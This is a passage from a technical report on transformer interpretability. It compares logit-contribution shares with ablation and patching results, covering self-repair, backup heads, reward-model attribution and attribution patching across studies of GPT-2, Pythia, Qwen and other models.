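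McGrath and colleagues added up the changes in all later layers' contributions after a layer was removed. At middle layers, these changes restored about 70 percent of the lost logits, so removing a layer that contributed 6 would lower the logit by about 1.8. At layer 23, a straight line relating the lost contribution to the later layers' response explained 92 percent of the variance. The 92 percent measures how predictable the response was, not its size, since a response that always restored exactly 10 percent of the loss would have 100 percent of its variance explained.

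Attention layers contributed more to the repair after early removals, while at layer 23 almost all of it came from the MLPs subtracting less. Much of the apparent self-repair at that depth is therefore a reduction in erasure that already happens in the ordinary run.

Early layers, by contrast, contributed almost nothing directly, but removing them had large effects because later layers used their outputs. The late Gemma heads in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* also contributed little, at most 0.01 logits in either direction. The paper had used the signs of these contributions to label the heads as pushing toward the error or correcting it. Because the contributions were so small, the ranking was meaningless, and the paper relied on ablation instead.

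### Single heads on ordinary text

Removing a whole layer is a drastic change, and factual questions are a narrow kind of text, so Rushing and Nanda replaced the output of one head at a time with its output on unrelated text. They did this on a million tokens of the Pile, a large collection of text used to train the Pythia models, and ran similar tests on several other models.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied widely between heads and between tokens. Later components sometimes restored very little of an ablated head's contribution and sometimes restored more than the head had contributed, so that the correct token's logit rose. In Pythia-410M, the contribution of head L20H14 to a token had no clear relation to the effect of removing the head. An average restoration rate would therefore be a poor way to correct one head's share on one prompt.

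Part of the repair comes from the final normalization scale, which usually shrinks after an ablation. Rushing and Nanda put this part at around 30 percent. They calculated the figure as a fraction of the head's contribution, but they present it in their summary as a fraction of the self-repair. If a head contributes 1 logit and later changes restore 0.5 logits, including 0.3 logits from the scale, then the scale accounts for 30 percent of the contribution but 60 percent of the repair. They also capped each token's fraction between 0 and 100 percent, and they advise treating the result as a sign that the mechanism exists rather than as a precise estimate.

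They traced another part to a few neurons in the last MLP layer. When they ablated head L10H11 in Pythia-160M, the neuron that restored the most usually contributed negatively in the ordinary run and less negatively after the ablation. This is also anti-erasure, at a finer scale than McGrath and colleagues had measured. In Llama-7B, a single neuron out of 11,008 often made up for 10 percent of a head's contribution.

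The neurons responsible differed from prompt to prompt. No neuron was in the top ten on more than 16 percent of the tokens where the repair of L10H11 was greatest. Rushing and Nanda also suspect that about 40 percent of the neurons in the final layer make small changes that largely cancel. The strongest few can therefore appear to restore more than the whole layer does, for the same reason that positive shares can add up to more than 100 percent.

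Erasure and self-repair both make a contribution overstate the effect of removal, an error that Oskin also expected and measured.

### Backup heads

Some later heads take over a removed head's job more directly. In 2022, Wang and colleagues experimented on GPT-2 small by removing the "name mover" heads, which copy the right name in sentences like the one about Mary and John. Other heads, which the researchers called backup name movers, then began copying the name.

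*Conditional Co-Ablation* measured this in more detail. Removing the three main name movers lowered the logit difference between the two names only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. To check that the backups were responsible, the paper removed the name movers again but held the backups at their ordinary outputs. This lowered the difference by a further 0.57 logits. The backups were already contributing in the ordinary run, but their shares there gave little idea of how much they would contribute after the removal.

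The paper also proves that a perfectly dormant backup can be impossible to find from the ordinary run. Its proof uses a backup and an irrelevant component that have the same activation, gradient and effect when removed alone. Once the main component is removed, only the backup affects the output. Logit shares from the ordinary run can't distinguish the two either, because neither affects the output in that run.

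The paper solves this by measuring each head's ablation effect with and without the name movers, then ranking the heads by how much the effect grows when the name movers are gone. This ranking placed a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best method that used only the intact model. The figure fell to about 40 percent when the name movers were left in and other sets of three heads, whose removal did similar damage, were taken out instead, so the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular.

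The evidence is weaker outside this example. In 12 tests involving several kinds of heads, the ranking agreed with a separate measure of repair 11 times, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. Another test used incomplete circuits, where a circuit is a set of components that is supposed to explain a behaviour. Adding the selected heads to an incomplete circuit worked better than adding random heads on all eight other models tested, but better than adding more heads of the same type, a stricter comparison, on only five.

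Wang and colleagues suspected that models have backups for damage that never happens in normal use because of dropout, a training method that switches off parts of a network at random. But the Chinchilla model showed the Hydra effect even though its developers trained it without dropout. Rushing and Nanda suggest that several heads can do the same job, and that the first one to do it also produces a signal that the job is done. If that head is missing, so is the signal, and a later head does the job. They found that GPT-2's backup heads copy names on ordinary text, and that these heads start copying in the Mary and John sentences when they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read. This fits the idea well, but Rushing and Nanda note that some other kinds of heads don't seem to have backups.

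### Does repair switch on, or was it there all along?

In the model by McGrath and colleagues, self-repair works like a switch, and the later component does nothing until x changes. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that real components respond gradually, and that researchers mistook the gradual response for a switch because an ablation tests only one altered value.

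They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the preference for the right answer. Ahmad and colleagues changed these neurons in steps, using pairs of statements that differed in a single fact. At a dose of λ = 1, the neurons had their normal values. At λ = −1, they had their values from the opposite statement, and λ = 0 was halfway between. At each dose, the researchers measured how much a later neuron or other small component r supported the right answer, and fitted a straight line:

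Eᵣ(λ) = ownᵣ + γᵣλ

Of the 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and straight lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at two intermediate doses fairly well. A component that switched on only when the signal disappeared would have produced a flat line and then a jump. The slope was negative for 52 of the components, so they supported the answer more, or opposed it less, as the main neurons' signal weakened. Ahmad and colleagues call these components counterweights.

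They conclude that self-repair is the release of opposition already present in the ordinary run. This matches the MLPs and neurons that stop subtracting, but a negative slope doesn't always mean opposition. If own is 1.2 and γ is −0.6, a component contributes 0.6 in the ordinary run and 1.2 at λ = 0, so it supports the answer in both cases. In GPT-2 small, Ahmad and colleagues found that seven of the ten heads they could test in the Mary and John task followed the law, all with negative slopes. Some backup heads could fit such a line without ever having lowered the right name's logit.

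The study is good evidence that many responses are gradual, but weaker evidence that all self-repair has one cause. It selected components whose output directions favour or suppress words about truth and falsity, and used only one task apart from the GPT-2 check. It also measured total effects, so its values aren't logit contributions. The final normalization scale explained at most 4.5 percent of the responses that Ahmad and colleagues checked, far less than the roughly 30 percent Rushing and Nanda reported. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because replacing a neuron's value with its value on the opposite statement may not shorten the residual stream the way removing a head usually does.

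### Less repair in larger models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, put these mechanisms into one sum. They removed heads that help retrieve the right name in the Mary and John task and split the resulting drop in the logit difference:

drop = removed contribution − released suppression − backup response − normalization change

When Gupta and colleagues removed ten heads from GPT-2 XL, the total repair was 0.97 logits. Released suppression, the amount by which copy-suppressing heads subtract less than before the removal, restored 0.32 logits. The backup response, the net change in the contributions of all other heads and MLPs, restored 0.51.

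They then compared six Pythia models of different sizes, removing a contribution of about 0.8 logits from each. A negative drop means the model favoured the right name more strongly after the removal.

| Model | Contribution removed | Drop in logit difference | Part restored | Drop with selected backups and suppressors frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% | 0.73 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% | 0.82 |
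| Pythia 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% | 0.46 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% | 1.77 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% | 0.91 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% | 1.02 |

The three smaller models restored everything they had lost, while the two largest restored only about a third. One reason is that the smaller models had more suppression to release. In the ordinary run, the suppressing heads lowered the logit difference by about 1.1 logits in the 410-million-parameter model, but by only 0.2 in the largest.

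The last column shows the result when Gupta and colleagues held the main responding heads at their ordinary outputs. The drop grew in every model, so these responses protect the answer. In the three largest models, the drop exceeded the contribution removed because other components kept reacting, and some of their reactions made the damage worse. In the largest model, the net response of the attention heads was only 0.07 logits, but freezing just the selected backups increased the drop by 0.30. A small net response can therefore hide useful changes that others offset, though Gupta and colleagues haven't yet tested whether this explains the difference between model sizes.

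Size alone doesn't determine how much a model restores. McGrath and colleagues found about 70 percent restoration at the middle layers of a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 32 percent here in a model of nearly the same size. They removed whole attention layers and tested factual recall, so the two percentages come from different interventions on different tasks.

The models in the studies by Ahmad, Gupta and their colleagues came out between 2019 and 2024. Evidence from 2025 models is less direct. Gema and colleagues compared their logit-based ranking of heads with one from causal attribution, and the two top-ten lists shared only two heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. Self-repair could cause this disagreement, but so could heads that act mainly through later layers. The comparison doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

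## How well do shares predict ablation and patching results?

Even if later layers partly compensate for a missing component, a list of contributions could still show which components matter most. Oskin tested this on the 46,080 neurons and attention channels of the GPT-2-sized model from the earlier sections. For each prediction, Oskin ranked the components by their signed contributions to the predicted token, set the highest ones to zero at the position where the model makes the prediction, and let the remaining components recompute. The control removed the same number of randomly chosen components.

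Removing the top 128 components, less than 0.3 percent of the total, changed nearly every prediction. Random removals never changed more than 5 percent of them. When removing components from the top of the list changed the prediction, it took a median of 13 removals. In the twelve models that other groups trained, the median prediction changed after 8 to 64 removals, depending on the model. Replacing the components' outputs with average outputs or outputs from other inputs, instead of zero, changed the same fraction of predictions to within seven percentage points.

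The contributions were much worse at predicting the size of the damage. If nothing else in the model changed, removing a set of components would lower the target's logit by the sum of their contributions. The actual drop was 42 percent of that sum for 4 components, 50 percent for 16 and 47 percent for 64. Oskin attributes the difference to self-repair, although some of it could come from the smaller normalization scale.

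Ranking components by share can be useful even when the shares overstate the effect of removing them by a factor of two. Suppose the target token's logit is 3 higher than the next highest, and the removed components contributed 8 to it. If removing them lowers the target's logit by only 4 and leaves the other token's logit the same, the model's answer still changes.

For single components, the share of the contributions to a token correlated at 0.60 with the drop in the token's logit when the component was removed. The average drop was about a third of a logit for components with shares below 5 percent, about 0.8 logits for those between 5 and 15 percent, and more than 2 logits for those above 15 percent. A correlation of 0.60 means that a straight line explains only 36 percent of the variance, so one component's share is a rough guide to the effect of removing it.

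The ranking also favoured late layers. In Oskin's model, the later half of the layers contributed about twice as much as the earlier half. But removing the top 16 components from the later half changed 32 percent of predictions, compared with 29 percent for the earlier half. (This didn't always happen in the other models.)

### A reward model with the opposite result

Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, found a much larger mismatch between early and late layers in reward models. A reward model is a language model that scores a whole response instead of predicting the next token, and developers use its scores to train chatbots. It replaces the unembedding, which has one direction per token, with a single direction w:

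reward = w · h + b

Here h is the final vector at the last token of the response, and b is a constant. Since h is still a sum of component outputs, a component's contribution is its output's dot product with w. The zero point is still arbitrary, even though there is no rival token to choose. Training compares the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to every reward would not affect it. The natural reference point is therefore the other response.

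Nadaf studied two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM. Each has 32 layers and so 64 components, counting each attention layer and each MLP layer as one. To test patching, Nadaf took a better and a worse response and copied a component's activations from the run on the worse response into the run on the better one. Nadaf then ranked the components by the absolute size of their contributions and again by the absolute size of their patching effects. The two rankings were compared using a rank correlation, which is 1 when the orders match, 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

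| Type of pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

On the Skywork helpfulness pair, the last three MLPs made the largest contributions (5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 reward units) but had almost no effect when Nadaf patched them. The largest patching effects came from the first two MLPs (30.31 and 11.53) and the first attention layer (6.09). On the correctness pair, three attention layers between layers 9 and 14 had the largest effects.

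Each correlation in the table comes from a single pair of responses. Some have low p-values (0.0002 for Skywork on helpfulness), but these are calculated across the 64 components on that one pair and don't show that another pair would give a similar result. The attribution half of the finding has more support, because the last MLP was among the ten largest contributors on at least 192 of 200 pairs in each of the three categories, for both models. Patching takes about 30 minutes per pair on one graphics processor, compared with 10 seconds for attribution.

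The contributions themselves also have two problems. First, Nadaf takes w directly from the reward head's weights, so the contributions omit the final normalization, including the learned gain that makes some dimensions count more than others. Second, ArmoRM scores 19 separate qualities and weights them differently for each prompt, but Nadaf uses the plain average of the 19 directions. ArmoRM's contributions therefore only approximate how it reaches a particular reward.

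### Why both results can be right

Oskin and Nadaf both compared contributions with interventions, but their tests differ in almost every other way.

| | Oskin | Nadaf |
|---|---|---|
| Component | Neuron or attention channel | Whole attention or MLP layer |
| Ranking | By signed contribution | By size, ignoring the sign |
| Positions changed | Only the one making the prediction | As many as the two texts share |
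| Replacement | Zero | Activations from the worse response |
| Comparison | Top of the list, removed together | All 64, patched one at a time |

The difference in token positions probably matters most. A layer's contribution to the reward measures what it writes at the last token, but Nadaf's patch also changes what it writes at earlier tokens. An early MLP may write nothing in the direction w at the last token and still process every word of the response, producing information that later attention layers use. It would then correctly have both a contribution of zero and a large patching effect.

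The patch could also disrupt the model's processing more than a change of response normally would. The two runs share a prompt, so their activations are the same until the responses diverge. But Nadaf copies activations position by position, and the tenth word of one response usually has nothing to do with the tenth word of the other. Patching an early MLP therefore gives later layers information about the wrong words. The effect of 30.31 for the first MLP is nearly five times the average gap of 6.4 between better and worse responses in that category. This suggests the patch disrupted the model's processing, rather than just making the better response look more like the worse one.

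Nadaf explains the tiny effects of the late MLPs by redundancy, with other paths compensating when one changes. This can't explain the last MLP's effect, because no layer runs after it and only the final normalization can respond. There are two simpler explanations. If the 5.60 is the MLP's contribution to the better response alone, the MLP may contribute nearly as much to the worse one, so swapping the two outputs would change little. The patch could also miss the last token, because it starts at the beginning of the text and covers only as many positions as the shorter text has. If the worse response is shorter, the patch stops before the last token of the better one, and the last MLP's patching effect is zero however much it contributes.

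The choice of reference point matters too. If a patch replaces a component's output with its output from another run, and nothing else changes, the logit falls by the difference between the two contributions, so that difference is the right quantity to compare with the patching result. In the toy example, head A contributes 6 to the logit for "Mary". If it contributes 5 on the other prompt, patching it lowers the logit directly by only 1, so its 60 percent share is the wrong number for predicting the effect.

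Ignoring signs can hide a disagreement as well as create one. When we removed MLP B from the toy network and recomputed the final scale, the logit rose by 3.4, although B's contribution of +4 suggested that it would fall. By size alone, 4 and 3.4 look like good agreement. Oskin's ranking uses signs to select the components whose removal should lower the target's logit, which is what the test measures.

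Whole layers are also harder to replace cleanly than single neurons. A layer's contribution is the sum of thousands of smaller contributions that partly cancel, and its output carries information that later layers need. Removing 16 neurons or channels leaves most of that information intact, but replacing a whole layer's output does not.

A rank correlation over every component can be low even when two methods identify the same important ones. Jantsch and colleagues compared activation patching with scores traced back through several layers, and found a rank correlation of 0.39 across 1,024 attention heads in a Llama model. About 900 of those heads had almost no effect when patched, so their order was mostly noise. Such noise is unlikely to explain Nadaf's result, because the components with the largest patching effects were ranked low by attribution.

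### A test with the same positions and signs

The best existing evidence that these details matter comes from Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*. They gave Pythia-410M, a language model with 384 attention heads, prompts containing 200 symbols, each either B or C, followed by 50 copies of A. They measured how much the logit difference between two incorrect next words, "various" and "successful", changed when the number of B's rose from 50 to 150.

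Li and colleagues calculated how much each head's contribution to the logit difference changed between the two kinds of prompt. They added up these changes for sets of heads and compared each sum with the result of intervening on the whole set. One intervention set the heads' outputs to zero, and the other replaced them with their averages from prompts with the opposite count. They measured the contributions and intervened at the last position of the prompt, and they kept the signs of both the contributions and the intervention results.

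Across 500 sets of heads for each of four ways of ordering the symbols, the summed contributions correlated with the ablation effects at 0.841 to 0.923 and with the patching effects at 0.755 to 0.884. These relationships are much stronger than Nadaf's. But a high correlation doesn't mean the predicted sizes are right, since the correlation would still be 1 if every real effect were half the predicted one.

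The task was also simple and artificial, so it is unclear how far the result extends. When Gupta and colleagues removed name-retrieving heads from a Pythia model of the same size, the rest of the model fully compensated, so adding up contributions would have predicted a drop that didn't happen.

Li and colleagues also tested the effect of position by ablating small sets of heads selected for their influence at the last position. Ablating these heads at that position removed 65.5 to 91.6 percent of the effect of changing the count. Ablating selected heads only at the positions of the symbols removed at most 5.9 percent. This shows that the same head can have a large effect at one position and almost none at others, so it is risky to compare a contribution at one position with a patch at many. It doesn't show that earlier positions are unimportant in general, because the selection favours the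 last position.

They also prove a bound on the error. Let F be the sum of the changes in a set's contributions, and let ε be the most that normalization and the responses of later components can add or subtract. Then:

|intervention effect − F| ≤ ε

The theorem follows almost directly from the definition of ε and doesn't guarantee that ε is small. But it shows why weak effects are harder to predict in percentage terms. Changing the count moved the logit difference by 0.239 with one ordering of the symbols and by 3.184 with another. An ε of 0.2 would be 84 percent of the first effect but only 6 percent of the second.

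### An experiment that would separate the causes

Li and colleagues used a different model and task from Nadaf's, so their result can't show which difference produced the negative correlations. To find out, researchers could take one reward model and a large set of response pairs, and change one feature of the test at a time. For each component, they would first compute its contribution at the last token of the better response minus its contribution at the last token of the worse one. They would then compare this difference with the effects of three patches:

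1. Exchange the component's output just before the final normalization, so that no other component can respond. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) uses this patch to measure direct effects.
2. Exchange the output at the last token only, and let all later layers recompute.
3. Exchange the output at every position, as Nadaf did.

If the contributions include the learned gain, any disagreement with the first patch must come from the normalization scale. If agreement drops from the first patch to the second, later layers are responding to the change at the last token. If it drops from the second to the third, the drop comes from what the component writes at earlier positions. Repeating all three patches with heads and neurons instead of whole layers, and with and without signs, would show how much those choices affect the agreement.

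I'd expect the largest fall between the second and third patches, at least for early layers.

Computing time is the main obstacle. At Nadaf's speed of 30 minutes for 64 patches, running both the second and third patches on 100 pairs would take about 100 hours on one GPU.

It isn't always desirable for shares to agree with patching results. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) looks for heads that resolve the conflict when the worked examples in a prompt contradict each other. Patching an earlier head that detects the contradiction can remove the contradiction itself, so the output changes even though that head doesn't resolve the conflict. The paper uses logit attribution instead to avoid these false positives.

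### Heads that retrieve facts from a long text

In their retrieval study, Gema and colleagues tested a ranking by logit contribution on larger and newer models. Their score compares a head's contribution to the answer from a hidden fact with its contribution from the rest of the text. They chose heads using one set of questions and tested them on 800 others, measuring overlap with the correct answer.

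In Qwen3-8B, disabling the top 5 heads by logit contribution lowered the overlap from 0.401 to 0.321, and disabling the top 50 lowered it to zero. Disabling random heads left it between 0.358 and 0.402. An older method, which looks for heads that attend to a word and then copy it, did much worse at finding the important heads. Disabling its top 50 left an overlap of 0.292. Across six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, disabling the top 50 heads by logit contribution brought the overlap close to zero in five and to 0.077 in the sixth.

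To test whether the logit contributions explained this success, Gema and colleagues built a second score that made the same comparison between the fact and the rest of the text but used only the heads' attention weights. With 50 heads disabled, the logit-based ranking did more damage in Qwen3-8B, where it reduced overlap to 0 compared with 0.148 for the attention-based ranking, and in Qwen3-32B (0.077 compared with 0.346). The two rankings did about equally well on two other models. On Gemma-3-27B, the attention-based ranking was better with 20 heads disabled, with an overlap of 0.118 compared with 0.369 for the logit-based ranking. Measuring logit contributions therefore helped in several models, but much of the ranking's success came from comparing the fact with the rest of the text.

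The damage was also fairly specific, since the same ablations left the models' arithmetic and recall of facts from training close to normal. On a separate test of combining facts from several paragraphs, disabling the top 50 heads cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 55 to 8 percent.

This is good evidence that contributions can identify an important group of heads, but it doesn't test whether larger contributions predict larger effects. Gema and colleagues disabled a head by replacing its query, the vector that determines where it attends, with an average query at every position. The head's query no longer depended on the question, but the head could still write to the residual stream, so the experiment didn't subtract the contribution that the score had measured.

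The evidence for individual heads is weaker, because the ten highest-scoring heads had little overlap with the ten that mattered most when patched one at a time. Both lists could be correct, since if two heads can each supply the answer alone, patching one may have little effect, while disabling both removes the answer. Gema and colleagues therefore treat their top heads as important as a group, but not necessarily individually.

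### Another method with the same name

van Breda and Acar (2026), in *Explaining the Explainer*, report that "direct logit attribution" is a poor way to find the components that a model uses. They studied a transformer for symbolic regression, which takes a set of data points and writes a formula that fits them. But their method isn't the one that this report describes. They patched out one component at a time, reran the model, and ranked the components by how much the logit changed. That measures a total effect.

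To test the ranking, van Breda and Acar started with every component patched out and restored them in order of effect, largest first. The score for the correct token, such as "sin", didn't improve over the first 50 components, and they had to restore almost all of them before the model worked properly. This is evidence that single-component patching can be a poor guide to which components work together. It doesn't show that logit shares would do badly, because van Breda and Acar didn't compute them.

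Logit shares wouldn't apply directly to the components they tested. Their model has an encoder that reads the data and a decoder that writes the formula, and they patched only the encoder. The encoder's components don't write to the decoder's residual stream, so they have no terms of their own in the sum that gives a token's logit. They can affect that logit only through the decoder, so a list of direct contributions would omit them however important they were.

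## When shares and interventions disagree, which answers the question?

Removing a component with a large share can change little, and removing one with a small share can change the model's answer. Both measurements can be correct, because a share measures what the component added to the answer's logit in an ordinary run, while an ablation tests whether the model still gives that answer without the component. Researchers can also remove everything except a chosen set of components to test whether that set can produce the answer alone.

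Suppose two heads each contribute 4 to the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", an MLP contributes −3, and none of them responds to changes in the others. The difference is 5, so each head has a share of 80 percent. Removing one head leaves a difference of 1, so the model still prefers "Mary" and neither head is necessary for that preference. Removing both leaves −3, so the model prefers "John". Either head is sufficient for the model to prefer "Mary", because it gives a difference of 4 when the other head and the MLP are removed.

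Oskin counted components in all three ways in the GPT-2-sized model with 46,080 neurons and attention channels. The counts are medians over many predictions.

| Question | Test | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Which components wrote toward the answer? | Add up the largest signed contributions until they reach 90 percent of the net total | 53 |
| Which can the answer not survive losing? | Zero the largest contributors, one more each time, until the answer changes | 13 |
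| Which can produce the answer alone? | Keep a set of components and zero all the others at that position | 8 |

Removing 13 components can change an answer even though it takes 53 to account for most of its logit, because the removals only have to eliminate the answer's lead over the strongest alternative. Oskin removed components in order of contribution, so the answer might stay the same if only one of the 13 were removed, and a smaller group chosen in another way might also change it.

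A component can also be necessary for reasons that have little to do with the task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, identified circuits of heads and MLP layers for six tasks in five models. They zeroed each task's circuit and measured accuracy on every task. With one method of finding circuits, zeroing a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than zeroing another task's circuit did. With a second method, the gap was 5.4 points. The circuits shared many MLP layers, which the models seem to need for almost everything. Circuits of single neurons were much more specific to their tasks, but few of their neurons recurred from one example to the next.

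### Searching for a sufficient set

To test a set of neurons and attention channels, Oskin zeroes all the others at the position where the model makes its prediction, then recomputes the set's activations from what is left. The set is sufficient if the model still predicts the same token.

The search starts with the components whose removal changed the answer. If these aren't enough for the model to predict the token, usually one of them has lost inputs it needs. The algorithm finds the component whose contribution has fallen furthest below its ordinary level, restores the components that feed it, and repeats until the model predicts the token again. It then drops the components that matter least, stopping when removing any one of those left would change the prediction.

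The need for inputs also explains why the largest contributors are rarely enough to reproduce the token. Keeping the eight components with the largest contributions reproduced it on only 7 percent of predictions, and keeping eight random components never did, although every prediction had a set of about eight that worked. In one example, where the model predicts "have", an attention channel in the second layer feeds several later members of the set. "Have" isn't among the 999 tokens that this channel's own output promotes most, so the channel would rank far down a list ordered by contribution to "have".

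The median of eight comes from 115 of 150 sampled predictions. Oskin excluded the 12 percent of the sample where the embedding alone gave the right token. The search failed on others even after collecting 489 components on average, and those predictions may need larger sets. The search also uses the answer at every step, so it shows that a small sufficient set exists but can't predict one in advance. The set is sufficient only at a single position. The whole model still processes the rest of the text, and the attention channels in the set can read the results.

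Many predictions have more than one sufficient set. When Oskin started the search from random components instead, it succeeded almost as often (85 percent of the time, compared with 89) and found sets of the same median size. About half of the pairs of sets shared at least half their members, but a fifth of the pairs shared none. A sufficient set is therefore one way the model can produce the answer, and starting the search from different components may find another.

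Zeroing most components at a position makes the test easier in one respect, because it removes components that favour other tokens. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) found this problem when it kept selected heads and zeroed the rest. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, one selection of heads retained much of the accuracy on its own, but removing it did far less damage than removing another selection. The retained accuracy could reflect redundancy between heads, or the removal of heads that had been interfering.

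Oskin ran two checks that address parts of this worry. The first filled the emptied position with the output of the fixed linear maps that describe most of what each layer adds. A simpler search then needed a median of 18 components, compared with 16 when everything else was zero. The second moved the sufficient sets to contexts where the model would normally predict a different token. Only 7 percent still produced the original token, so most sets don't produce the same token regardless of context.

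### Choices that change an ablation's result

Setting a component's output to zero removes everything it wrote. Replacing the output with its average across prompts removes only what varies between them, and replacing it with its value from another prompt keeps whatever the two prompts have in common.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) shows that an intervention's result can depend on the replacement value. Its example is a tiny transformer whose algorithm is known because a compiler wrote its weights from a program. At each position, the model outputs the fraction of characters so far that were "x". One connection, from the input to an attention head, matters only because it carries the positions of the tokens. These are the same for every text of a given length, so replacing the connection's value with one from another text changes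 nothing, but replacing it with zero breaks the model. Whether the connection belongs to the circuit depends on whether keeping track of position counts as part of the task. In an earlier test, three circuit-finding algorithms scored imperfectly because their results were compared with the circuit implied by zero replacement, while the algorithms themselves used values from other inputs. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of replacement for both, all three algorithms found the circuit perfectly.

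They also retested the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found in GPT-2 small for sentences like the one about Mary and John. Wang and colleagues had replaced everything outside the circuit with averages, and the circuit recovered 87 percent of the full model's logit difference. The score fell when the retest used values from other prompts instead of averages, and also when it replaced outputs at every token position instead of only at those outside the circuit. The score rose when the retest replaced individual connections instead of whole outputs, with a median well over 100 percent when the token positions were specified.

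Even the order of averaging mattered, as it does for shares. Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores when they averaged the prompts' percentages than when they divided one average logit difference by the other. A few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. They conclude that the best circuit for a set of prompts is undefined until the researcher also specifies the ablation method and the metric.

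Two papers from 2026 support this. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a simple copying task in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. Keeping every outgoing connection of the selected components, instead of only the selected connections, raised a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Circuits found with common and rare tokens looked different but mostly worked on each other's tokens. Repeated searches with the same kind of token also gave different circuits, which resembles the alternative sufficient sets in Oskin's model. In *Circuit Condensation*, circuits for completing Python documentation worked when the rest of the model received values from another prompt. When it received average values instead, two circuits scored 0.00, while a third still scored 0.92.

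Some results depend less on the replacement value. Changing it hardly affected how often Oskin's removals changed the answer, and Li and Subramani reached the same conclusions whether they used averages or zeros. Those ablations replaced a small or moderate part of the model, while a sufficiency test replaces nearly all of it. *Circuit Condensation* also suggests that sensitivity to the replacement value grows with the number of connections removed. So the value probably matters more for claims that a set is sufficient than for claims that it is necessary.

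Activation patching adds a choice of direction. A researcher can copy an activation from an altered prompt into the original run and see whether the answer breaks, or copy one from the original into the altered run and see whether the answer returns. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe these as tests of necessity and sufficiency, respectively. They can give opposite results for the same head:

| How the model uses two heads | Patch one head in the original run | Patch one head in the altered run |
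|---|---|---|
| It needs both | Answer changes | Answer does not return |
| Either is enough | Answer stays | Answer returns |

This test shows a weaker form of sufficiency than Oskin's, because the rest of the altered run is still active and may supply much of what is needed to produce the answer.

### Activations the model never produces

A patched run combines activations from two inputs, possibly in a way that no single input would produce. Replacing activations with their averages has a similar problem. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) tests circuits this way but acknowledges the objection that averages can put a model in unusual states and remove variation it relies on.

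Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, found a case where copying part of an activation has a larger effect than copying all of it. They used distributed alignment search, which learns a direction in the residual stream and copies only the component along that direction from another input. A small Qwen model completes a movie review with "great" or "terrible". Copying the entire final state from a negative review into the run on a positive one changes the log odds exactly as much as changing the review itself. Copying only the component along the learned direction changes them three times as much.

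Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, when the changes are small enough to treat as linear, the effects of perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of the whole. If one part has 300 percent of the effect, the rest must have −200 percent. Interventions are therefore subject to the same cancellation that lets one component have a share above 100 percent. The direction had been trained to produce the largest possible effect, which favoured a direction whose effect the rest of the state partly cancelled. When they instead trained it to match the effect of changing the input, most of the excess disappeared. A larger effect from a learned intervention is therefore not, on its own, better evidence about what the network does.

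### Attribution patching is an estimate

Patching every component separately is slow, so researchers often use attribution patching, which estimates all the effects from two ordinary runs and one gradient calculation. If a component's activation changes from a to a′ and the output is f, then:

estimated effect = (a′ − a) · (gradient of f at a)

The gradient includes the responses of later components, but treats them as linear. For the last MLP, with the final scale fixed, no later component responds and the gradient of a token's logit is u/σ, so attribution patching's estimate is exactly the change in the MLP's contribution. For earlier components, the estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose a later neuron outputs zero until its input passes 5, after which its output rises one for one with the input. A patch that moves the input from 4 to 8 raises the output by 3, but the gradient at 4 is zero,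 so attribution patching estimates no effect through this neuron.

Researchers had suspected LayerNorm of causing much of this error. Baroni and colleagues tested this on their version of GPT-2 small without LayerNorm, using 480 Mary and John prompts. They compared the estimated and actual effects of patching the residual stream before each layer. The estimates were no better than those for the fine-tuned control (the average improvement was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082 across layers), so the error in this test must come mainly from other non-linear steps.

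How well attribution patching estimates the results of activation patching also varies between models. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) studied two models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They changed the instruction, for example from "left" to "right", and measured how patching each of several layers affected the error in the predicted movement. Attribution patching correlated with activation patching at 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but only 0.089 in π0.5, which is indistinguishable from no correlation. In four of π0.5's layers, changing a direction word had a strongly negative effect that attribution patching estimated as slightly positive or close to zero. Leaving out the direction words raised the correlation only to 0.097, so those words don't explain the whole failure.

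Different approximations can also disagree. Li and Subramani compared a method that averages gradients at several points between two inputs with one that replaces the gradient with a rule for passing credit backward. The two methods' scores for the same components had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. Their circuits for the same task shared 23 percent of their combined components, less than the 56 percent shared by the first method's circuits for two different tasks. When logit shares disagree with attribution patching, a researcher should therefore rerun the most important cases with real activation patching before concluding that the shares are wrong.

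### Can a share be better evidence than a patch?

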